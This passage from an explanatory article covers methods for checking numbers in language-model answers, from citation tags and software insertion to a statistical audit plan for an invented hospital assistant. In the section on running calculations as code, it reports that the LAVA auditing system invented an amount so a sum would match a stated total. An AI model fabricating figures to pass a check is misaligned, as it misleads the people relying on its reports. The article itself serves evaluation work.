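| Tolerance | *v* is within max(δ, ρ × abs(*r*)) of *r*, and the answer includes a word such as "about" | "about 5.8" for 5.7, with δ = 0.2 |

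In the tolerance rule, δ is the permitted absolute difference and ρ is the permitted relative difference. A hospital might require drug doses to match exactly, while a statistics agency might require growth rates to match only to the first decimal place.

Solatorio proves that the system is sound, meaning that it marks a number as verified only if some record matches it under the policy. The system also fails closed, meaning that a number stays unverified if it has no tag, its tag names a record that doesn't exist, or the match fails. Both results follow directly from how the program assigns the marks.

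The proofs are correct, but they cover only the comparison between a number and a record. They don't establish that the record is accurate, that the policy suits the purpose, or that the tag names the right record. If a record contained the garbled Gujarat interest rate of 1100 per cent, for example, the system would verify that figure. Solatorio acknowledges that the system can't guarantee that the data is true or the reasoning is sound.

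#### Where the guarantee is weak

Whether a number passes can depend on the policy. The paper's introduction gives a growth rate of 6% as an example of a model error, when the official figure is 5.7%. In a later section, the same 6% passes under a policy that rounds to whole numbers. Readers therefore need to know the policy to interpret the check mark.

The rounding rule also accepts figures that aren't rounded versions of the source value. It rounds both numbers to the nearest whole number, so 6.4% passes for 5.7%, since both become 6. In the invented trial, 23 of 508 is 4.53%, which rounds to 5, so 5.4%, which swaps the digits of 4.5%, would also pass. FAITH's scoring rule would reject both errors because it rounds only to the precision of the less precise number. A simple fix would be to round the reference value to the answer's precision and then require an exact match.

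The exact rule, by contrast, flags correctly rounded numbers. The World Bank's database gives Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412%. In the paper's demonstration, the model wrote 5.69%, and the exact rule flagged it. The rule would also flag 5.7%, which the introduction calls the official figure.

Rounding to fewer decimal places doesn't always make the rule more lenient. The numbers 5.49 and 5.51 match when rounded to one decimal place, since both become 5.5, but not when rounded to whole numbers, since they become 5 and 6. Solatorio proves that relaxing a policy never removes a check mark, provided the relaxed policy keeps all the rules of the stricter one. Replacing one-decimal rounding with whole-number rounding doesn't meet that condition, so it can remove a check mark.

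Solatorio's alias rule doesn't require the answer to state the scale. If a record contains $150,000,000 and the policy allows millions, an answer of "$150" passes. Llama 3.3 70B often made this mistake on FAITH. A developer could catch it by accepting "$150" only when the word "million" appears beside it.

A number can also pass the check when it is tagged with the wrong record. Suppose the model writes "On the drug, 8.0% of patients had an event" but tags the 8.0% with the placebo group's record. The number matches the record, so the program gives it a check mark. The program never compares the record's entity or year with the sentence.

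An experiment by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggests that many readers would miss the mismatch even if the source details showed it. They asked 60 people to find errors in basketball summaries. Each planted error replaced one statistic with another from the same game that differed by at most two. In half of the summaries, people could hover over a number to see which statistic it was. They decided 20% faster with this help, but were no better at finding the errors.

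#### How many numbers get checked

The guarantee applies only to numbers the model tags. An answer with 20 numbers and one check mark would satisfy it even if the other 19 were wrong. Gupta's checker has the same gap, because it inspects only the numbers the model lists. In the small test, the checker passed one statement because the lists were empty, and all three people rejected that statement.

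No published figure seems to exist for the share of numbers that models tag under Proof-Carrying Numbers. Solatorio reports only that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" and calls for more research. The World Bank's blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* says that the system checks every value the model generates and that readers should treat unmarked numbers as unverified, but it gives no coverage figure. The page for the code release, the World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, doesn't give one either.

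A program could easily measure coverage by extracting all the numbers from a set of answers and calculating the share with a valid tag. It could also label the rest "not checked", so that readers wouldn't have to notice a missing mark. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers notice when a mark is missing, and Solatorio leaves the study of readers' behaviour to future work.

### Letting software insert the number

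Another approach is to have software fill in the numbers. In SymGen, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built in 2023, the model writes the name of a field in the source data, and software replaces the name with the field's value. For the invented trial, the model might write a reference to "drug group, events", and the software would insert 23, so the model couldn't miswrite it as 32.

The model can still choose the wrong field. In 20 basketball summaries per model, GPT-3.5 made 23 wrong references per 10,000 and GPT-4 made 48. These rates are close to the pooled rate of 29 errors per 10,000 for people typing from a form, a similar task because named fields resemble the labelled boxes on a form. A trial report in ordinary prose has no such fields until a person or another model extracts them, and that step can introduce errors.

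Writing references made some of these older models worse at the rest of the task. On 32 questions about companies' finances, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% when it had to use references. GPT-4's share fell from 94% to 88%, a difference of two questions. In up to 4% of outputs, depending on the model and task, the model also named a field that didn't exist, so the software couldn't insert a value.

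A test found no clear benefit from using insertion to stop a model from replacing the document's figure with one from memory, although insertion should also prevent this error. GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists from data containing altered facts. When the prompt contained no examples, accuracy was 72% with references and 69% without them. When it contained examples, accuracy was 79% either way. The test covered all kinds of facts, and the model could still write a remembered fact as ordinary text instead of using a reference.

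Newer systems enforce the separation more strictly. In *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026), a model that writes maths questions may not write any numbers. It writes a template with named slots and the conditions that the values must meet. A program then draws the values, checks the conditions and calculates the answer. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes software that fills placeholders for names and other personal details in artificial medical notes and records the position of each inserted value. An auditor could use that record to trace each value to its source. Neither system writes answers from existing documents, so these papers don't measure how often a model would choose the wrong figure from a real report.

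Software that inserts numbers doesn't check the words around them either. "The drug raised the event rate to 4.5%" can be false even if it inserted the 4.5% from the right field.

### Running calculations as code

References and tags work for numbers that the source states directly. For a calculated number, the model can write the formula and let a program compute the result. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 200 school maths problems with one number made very large, up to seven digits. GPT-4 solved 64% when it did the arithmetic in its written reasoning, 75% when it put formulas inside SymGen references, and 79.5% when it wrote an ordinary program. On the original problems, which had small numbers, it solved 95% with all three methods, so code helped mainly when the arithmetic was hard. The programs still gave the wrong result for about a fifth of the hard problems, presumably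 because the model had set up the calculation wrongly.

A program could recalculate the 43% reduction in the invented trial and accept it, avoiding the false alarm that a plain search would raise. But suppose the model swaps the two groups' denominators and writes 1 − (23/512) ÷ (41/508). The result is 44%, the arithmetic is right, and all four inputs appear in the report. To catch this error, the program would have to match each number to the correct group.

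An auditor has to check the inputs as well as the arithmetic. *LAVA* (2026), a system that audits financial documents, recalculates the model's formula and compares the result with the correct one. In one case the paper describes, the system invented an amount to make the sum match the total stated in the document. Recalculation alone would pass that answer, but searching the document for each input would probably expose the invented amount. In another case, the system filled in a missing start date with the payment date. A search would not catch that error, because the payment date is in the document.

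Choosing the inputs may be the harder part even when the data is well organised. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) uses company filings in which every figure has a machine-readable label. It notes that the main difficulty is choosing between facts that the filing's structure makes equally valid, not reading the figures.

Calculated results also have to be copied correctly into the final text. In *ReasModel* (2026), which writes reports on mathematical models, one AI agent writes and runs a program, and fixed code records which program and inputs produced each file. The first agent then lists the fields that a second agent should quote. An auditor can use the records to trace a result without rerunning the program, but the second agent still copies the numbers, so the final text needs to be checked against the files.

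### When the check causes the error

A program that finds a mismatch can flag the number, remove it or replace it. Replacement is the riskiest, as Jayaraman found in a test of a phone app (*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, 2026). The app converts a photograph of a prescription to text, and a small language model lists the drugs with their doses, frequencies and durations. A "numeric grounding" step then replaces the model's frequency and duration with values it finds within 50 characters of the drug's name.

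Jayaraman tested the app on 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions. With the model Qwen3-0.6B, it identified 28 drugs correctly but gave five of them a wrong frequency or duration. The model had extracted all five correctly, but the grounding step replaced the values with wrong ones. It changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because the 50 characters extended into the line for metformin, and cetirizine from five days to three because the characters extended into the line for azithromycin.

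All five errors came from two prescriptions that Jayaraman had photographed several times, so there were two distinct mistakes. The step also corrected five other fields, so the total number of wrong fields did not change. Still, the app had introduced selection errors through a safeguard against invented numbers. Searching the prescription would not have caught them, because "twice a day" and "three days" both appeared there for other drugs.

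Removing an unsupported number is safer than risking a wrong one. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a research agent that checks each number in a results table against its recorded measurements. If no measurement is within 1% of the number, a program replaces it with dashes. This can delete a correct figure, but readers can see that something is missing, whereas they can't tell by looking that a dose on a prescription card is wrong.

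Jayaraman later limited the grounding step to the drug's own line. In a newer version of the app with a larger model, this reduced the dosing errors from 12 to 3 among 51 correctly identified drugs. One remaining error occurred because text extraction had put the dosing lines for two drugs after the second drug's name, so a number's line did not reliably show which drug it belonged to. The error rate on new photographs could be higher, because Jayaraman designed the fix after seeing these photographs and tested it on the same ones.

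## Designing an evaluation

Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers doctors' questions from trial reports. The assistant is invented, like the example trial. Doctors have asked it 400 questions, and each answer contains about five numbers. The hospital wants to know how often the assistant misstates numbers and what causes the errors, and it needs a plan for checking answers once the assistant is in daily use.

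### Rules to fix in advance

The team should write its rules for counting errors before anyone reads the model's answers, because people who have already seen the errors can choose rules that make the error rate look lower. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends that AI developers register their sampling method and decision criteria in advance for the same reason.

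Evaluators count each number in an answer, together with its unit and what it describes, as one item. They leave out numbers repeated from the question and labels such as "Table 2", which would only inflate the total used to calculate the error rate. If one misreading makes three numbers wrong, it counts as three errors. They count omissions separately.

A number matches the report if it meets these conditions:

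- Rounding the report's figure to the answer's precision gives the answer's figure. For 23 of 508 patients, 4.5% passes and 5.4% fails.
- The sign, unit and scale are right as written, so "3.5%" fails where the report supports 3.5 percentage points.
- A calculated figure follows from either the counts or the printed percentages. Both 43% and 44% pass for the reduction in risk.
- The figure belongs to the patient group, outcome and time point that the sentence names.

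The team also lists the critical numbers, which here are event counts, group sizes, event rates, treatment effects and doses. *Risk-based Clinical Data Management* (Nadolny, Celingant and colleagues, 2025), a draft chapter of the data managers' practice guide, recommends that trial teams identify critical data before the protocol is final. The team calculates a separate error rate for critical numbers and sets a stricter limit on it. These numbers also need at least two significant figures if the report gives that many, because the rounding rule would otherwise accept "about 10%" for 8.0%.

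A team with no earlier data may not know what acceptance limit is realistic. When Nahm and colleagues began their audits, the trial sites asked for one, but the researchers thought they had too little evidence to set it. They first compared sites and investigated any whose error rate fell outside the 95% interval for the whole trial. The hospital could run a pilot on 50 answers to set its limit, then leave those answers out of the final result. It should also save the sampling code and the exact version of each report, since *Measuring Data Quality* calls for enough documentation for a reader to redraw the sample and get the same error rate.

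### Two blind labellers and an adjudicator

Two labellers look up the correct value for each sampled number in the original report, not in the extracted text. The form shows the assistant's sentence with the number blanked out, for example "On the drug, ___ of 508 patients had an event". Each labeller fills in the blank and notes the page and row, or writes that the report doesn't contain the figure. A program compares their entries. If they differ, a third person settles the value from the report without seeing what the assistant wrote. The program compares the assistant's number with the agreed value only after these steps.

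Applying double entry to answers is slower than checking each answer by eye, but visual checks miss more errors and can lead labellers to accept a plausible wrong number.

Labellers shouldn't see an automatic checker's verdicts either. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed the model judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the judge. The judge's measured accuracy may therefore be too high.

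A model that checks for errors should not get a hint about how many to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested such hints in proofreading. When the prompt gave the true number of errors, GPT-5.4's score for counting them rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying them stayed at 0.20. GPT-5.4 was mostly repeating the number in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, identified more errors with the hint.

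The team should report the labellers' agreement separately for critical numbers. *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality* describes an HIV research network in Latin America and the Caribbean where local staff and visiting auditors checked the same 8,919 entries. Local staff judged 93% correct and the visitors 92%. But of 12 dates of death, local staff found none wrong and the visitors found four wrong. Twelve dates are too few to say which group was more accurate, but their disagreement about one of the most important items was not visible in the overall figures.

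### Tracing each error to its cause

For every wrong number, the team works forward from the printed page and stops at the first fault:

1. Does the extracted text contain the right figure? If not, text extraction caused the error.
2. Does the passage with the figure also contain its unit, year and patient group? If not, the cause is splitting.
3. Did the system retrieve that passage? If not, the cause is retrieval.
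4. If the model had everything it needed, the error arose in writing.

The team can test the diagnosis by repairing the faulty stage and asking the question several more times. If the answers are still wrong, a later stage is probably at fault too.

Some errors share a common cause. When Nahm and colleagues found one, they looked for the same pattern throughout the database and corrected every instance. Nadolny and colleagues likewise argue that checking a sample of trial data against patients' charts should be mainly a way to find such causes, because correcting one entry leaves its cause in place. For example, if the assistant's text extraction drops decimal points from one journal's tables, the team should check all reports from that journal for the same error. After repairing the system, the team needs a fresh sample to measure it, because a repair designed around known errors will look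 better on those errors than on new ones.

### How many numbers to check

The 3/*n* limit used earlier for copied lists also determines the sample size here. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent numbers, to 5% and solving for the error rate *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

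To show that the error rate is below 10 per 10,000, the hospital therefore needs to check about 3,000 numbers and find no errors. If it finds any, it needs to check more.

| Wrong numbers found | 95% upper limit | Numbers needed to show a rate below 50 per 10,000 | Numbers needed to show a rate below 10 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 950 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1,260 | 6,300 |
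| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 1,550 | 7,750 |

It's usually better to allow a few errors in the test than to demand none. An assistant with a true error rate of 2 per 10,000, five times better than required, would get through 3,000 numbers without an error only 55% of the time. It would pass a test of 6,300 numbers that allows up to two errors 87% of the time. Before testing starts, the team has to decide how many errors to allow.

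Comparing two versions of the assistant takes a larger sample. Kaur calculates that an evaluation needs about 3,700 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

#### The "square root plus one" custom

*Measuring Data Quality* describes two common ways of choosing a sample size in trials. One adds one to the square root of the total, which for 400 answers gives a sample of 21. If each answer contains five numbers, that makes 105 numbers, and finding no errors in them only rules out error rates above about 2.9%. The other takes a tenth of the total, here 40 answers, and finding no errors in those rules out rates above 1.5%. Neither sample is large enough to show that the assistant meets a limit of 50 errors per 10,000 numbers (0.5%).

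The square root rule comes from agricultural inspection in the 1920s. Torbek's *Square Root of (N) + 1 Sampling Plan* (2009) defends it as statistically valid. An inspector using the rule samples 33 items from a batch of 1,000 and rejects the batch if any of them is defective. A batch with 0.153% defective items then passes 95% of the time, almost the same as under a widely used industrial standard. But that figure describes the supplier's risk of having a good batch rejected. The buyer's risk of accepting a bad batch is much greater, because a batch with about 8.5% defective items would still pass one time in twenty. *In Search of the √N + 1 Rule*, written by a consultant, lists it among rules of thumb that people often misuse. Both views are reasonable. The rule's risks can be calculated, but they are too high for this evaluation.

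### When errors cluster

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent errors, but wrong numbers probably cluster within answers. The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of values in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between values in the same cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured clustering in whether grounded answers named individuals, not in whether they misstated numbers. Four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

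If the correlation between numbers in the same answer is 0.25, five numbers per answer give a design effect of 2. The hospital then needs 6,000 clean numbers instead of 3,000. Kaur points out that this use of the design effect is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each answer its own error rate. In that model, the chance that an answer contains no errors is

∏ [1 − *p*(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + *i*ρ)], for *i* from 0 to *m* − 1

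With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.25, each clean answer provides as much evidence as 3.28 independent numbers. The design effect would give 2.5, which is more cautious here.

| Assumption | Upper limit from 21 clean answers | Clean answers needed to show a rate below 10 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.9% | 600 |
| Correlation 0.25, beta-binomial | 4.4% | 915 |
| Correlation 0.25, design effect | 5.7% | 1,200 |
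| All five numbers right or wrong together | 14% | 3,000 |

The team can't estimate the correlation between errors from a sample with no errors, so it has to take a value from the pilot or assume a high one. Errors may also cluster by report, since one bad scan can affect every question about that report. Asking one question about each of 400 reports is therefore better than asking ten about each of 40.

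If the sample contains errors, the team can calculate an interval for the error rate by bootstrapping, which means randomly redrawing the sample many times and recalculating the rate each time. It should redraw whole reports rather than single numbers, because errors can cluster within a report. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated similar clustering among texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, redrawing people but keeping all their texts produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 92% of the time. Redrawing both people and texts raised this to about 95%.

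### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

After the first evaluation, the hospital may want to track the error rate with an automatic checker instead of paying people to label every sample. It then has to correct the share of numbers flagged for missed errors and false alarms. If *r* is the true error rate, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false alarm rate, the share flagged is

*f* = *s* × *r* + *a* × (1 − *r*)

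Solving for *r* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and corrects estimates from imperfect screening tests:

*r* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to model judges. Suppose the hospital's checker flags 2% of numbers and has the 78.6% sensitivity that Khairy and colleagues measured for planted number changes. If its false alarm rate is 1%, the assistant's estimated error rate is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.786 − 0.01), or 1.3%. If the false alarm rate is one percentage point higher, at 2%, the estimate falls to zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

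#### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

The team can measure sensitivity by planting errors in answers that the labellers found correct. Anglin's tables imply that if the true sensitivity is about 80%, the team needs 245 planted errors to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, or 61 to estimate it to within 10. The team can measure the false alarm rate on unaltered numbers that the labellers confirmed.

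The planted errors should include many selection errors, since a checker is most likely to overlook these. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers swapped two columns and some rows in a table of extracted study data, which put wrong data in 40 cells, then asked a model to review the table. The model detected neither swap and cited page numbers in support of the wrong entries.

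The team should also send planted errors through the complete system, not just the checker. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food and drink ordering assistant whose automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and fixed rules and did not use the judge's scores. Testing the judge alone would not have exposed this disconnect. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't help either when nothing is flagged, because there is no signal to correct.

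#### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the sensitivity and the false alarm rate are estimates too. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty:

variance of *r* ≈ [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *a*)²

Here *n* is the number of values the checker examined, *m*₀ the number of confirmed correct values used to measure false alarms, and *m*₁ the number of planted errors. Suppose the checker flags 40 of the 2,000 values in the hospital's 400 answers. In calibration, it flagged 5 of 500 correct values and caught 44 of 56 planted errors. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.7%. With 5,000 correct values and the same false alarm rate, the interval narrows to 0.5% to 2.3%.

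When errors are rare, most of the calibration set should be correct numbers. Lee and colleagues' formula for dividing the work gives about 11 correct numbers for each planted error in this example. Too few correct numbers can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one of its data sets, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.

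The interval also doesn't account for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled this by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and varying the sensitivity and specificity each time. The hospital could do the same with trial reports.

#### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the checker catches natural errors as often as planted ones. If it catches 78.6% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, the true error rate in the example is 2.6%, twice the estimate. The team can test this assumption by running the checker on the errors its labellers found.

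A calibration may not carry over to a new version of the assistant either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals *s* − *a* and is zero for a judge that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3. Comparing the two models on these questions with one shared calibration gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The hospital should therefore recalibrate its checker after every model update.

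Counting errors by hand is sometimes more precise than correcting a checker's count. If people label 1,000 independent, randomly chosen numbers and find that 1.3% are wrong, the standard error of that rate is 0.36 percentage points. If the hospital uses those labels to calibrate the checker instead, the standard error is about 0.45 points, even if the checker then examines unlimited answers. If the checker's false alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the standard error would be about 0.23 points, and the checker would be worth using. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots, was accurate enough to beat human labelling alone. The hospital should base its official error rate on human labels until the checker's false alarm rate is very low.

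### Estimating the errors that both checkers missed

Human labellers miss errors too. The overlap between the errors that two independent checkers find gives an estimate of how many they missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, and *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection to estimate how many defects reviewers have missed.

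Suppose one checker finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second checker caught 24 of the first one's 40 errors, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all errors, its 30 are 60% of 50. Between them, the checkers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 errors, so they missed about 4. A version of the formula with less bias in small samples gives nearly the same total:

(40 + 1)(30 + 1)/(24 + 1) − 1 = 49.8

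False alarms make the estimate too high, so the lists should contain only errors that the adjudicator has confirmed. Ten false alarms on the second list would raise the simple estimate from 50 to 67.

The bigger problem is that checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are really 80 errors, of which 50 are easy to catch and 30 are hard. The first checker catches 80% of the easy ones and the second independently catches 60%, so they find 40 and 30, with 24 in common. Neither catches any hard ones. The counts are the same as before and the estimate is still 50, but the checkers have missed 34 errors instead of 4.

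The next table shows the true number of errors implied by different correlations between the two checkers' detections. All the rows fit the same counts of 40, 30 and 24.

| Correlation | True number of errors | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 4 |
| 0.28 | 60 | 14 |
| 0.46 | 80 | 34 |
| 0.63 | 200 | 154 |

The correlation between GPT-5.2's and Gemini's extraction errors, calculated earlier, was 0.63. Extracting data and checking answers are different tasks, so the last row doesn't predict how two model checkers would perform. But the counts alone can't rule out that result, and the estimate of 4 missed errors is best treated as a minimum.

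The team can learn more by giving both checkers the same planted errors and counting how many they both miss. The checkers should be likely to fail in different ways, as a person and a rule-based program are. Running one model several times is a poor substitute for a second checker. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the design effect to calculate how many independent verdicts a larger number of repeated verdicts is equivalent to. It does this separately for correct and incorrect items, because an accurate model will give the same verdict each time on either kind of item simply because that verdict is right.

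### A layered plan for daily use

Once the assistant is in use, it isn't practical for the hospital to have two people label every number. It can run quick checks on every number and have people review only those that look suspicious or could affect a patient.

| Check | Which numbers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | All | A person reviews any number the program can't find or recalculate; the program never replaces it |
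| Second model | Critical numbers | The model extracts the value from the original report without seeing the answer, and a person settles any disagreement |
| Human review | Every critical number in an answer that could change treatment | A person fills in the blanked-out number from the report before the doctor sees the answer |
| Random audit | A sample of numbers that passed or skipped the other checks | Two people label the sample blind, and the team updates the error rate |

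Rule matching comes first because it takes almost no compute, but it misses most selection errors, so a second model also checks the critical numbers. Both models may still choose the same wrong row, so a person has to check any numbers that a treatment decision depends on, even when the models agree.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the numbers that nobody reviews:

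remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of numbers reviewed)

Suppose 1.3% of numbers are wrong and people review 20% of them. If the first two checks direct reviewers to 70% of the errors, the error rate among the unreviewed numbers falls to 1.3% × 0.3/0.8, or 0.49%. If people review a random 20% instead, they find only 20% of the errors, and the rate among the unreviewed numbers stays at 1.3%. Random review is a poor way to remove errors, but the audit needs a random sample because numbers chosen by the other checks would give a misleading error rate.

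#### How much to audit

The amount of auditing can depend on recent results. *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* proposes a continuous sampling plan for typed data, which lets managers calculate the cost and the gain in quality beforehand. In the standard form of such a plan, staff check every item until they find a set number in a row without an error. They then check only a fraction of the items, and return to checking every item when they find an error.

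The hospital could require 100 clean answers in a row before it starts checking only one in ten. If 1% of answers contain an error, staff will check about 23% of answers on average and leave errors in 0.77% of all answers. If the error rate rises to 3%, they will check about 70% and leave errors in 0.90%. These figures assume that staff find and correct every error in the answers they check and that errors occur at random.

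Nadolny and colleagues also suggest adjusting the amount of source checking when a trial's staff or protocol changes. For the assistant, the equivalent changes would be a model update, a new text extractor or reports in an unfamiliar layout.

#### Where the evidence for each step comes from

Some of these steps have evidence from language models, while others rest mainly on clinical practice or general statistics.

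| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Rule matching | Direct: a program caught more misreported values in patient records than model judges did |
| Comparison with a second model | Direct but small: two studies of paired models, which also shared many errors |
| Tracing errors to a stage | Direct for separating retrieval from writing; the search for common causes comes from trial audits |
| Planted errors | Direct as a test of checkers; unproven as a guide to natural errors |
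| Rogan-Gladen correction | Tested on model judges, but not on misstated numbers |
| Blind double labelling | Carried over from data entry and medical reviews |
| Human review of all critical numbers | Carried over from clinical trials, where its sensitivity is unknown |
| Audits that expand after an error | Carried over from data entry and industrial inspection |
| Two-checker estimate | Carried over from ecology and software inspection |

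None of the studies described here tested the whole plan together, and the checks may catch more of the same errors than their separate results suggest. For the first few months, the hospital should therefore make the random audit large enough to measure the error rate among numbers that passed every other check. If the audit finds no errors and the correlation within answers is 0.25, the more cautious method requires about 240 answers to show that this rate is below 50 per 10,000.
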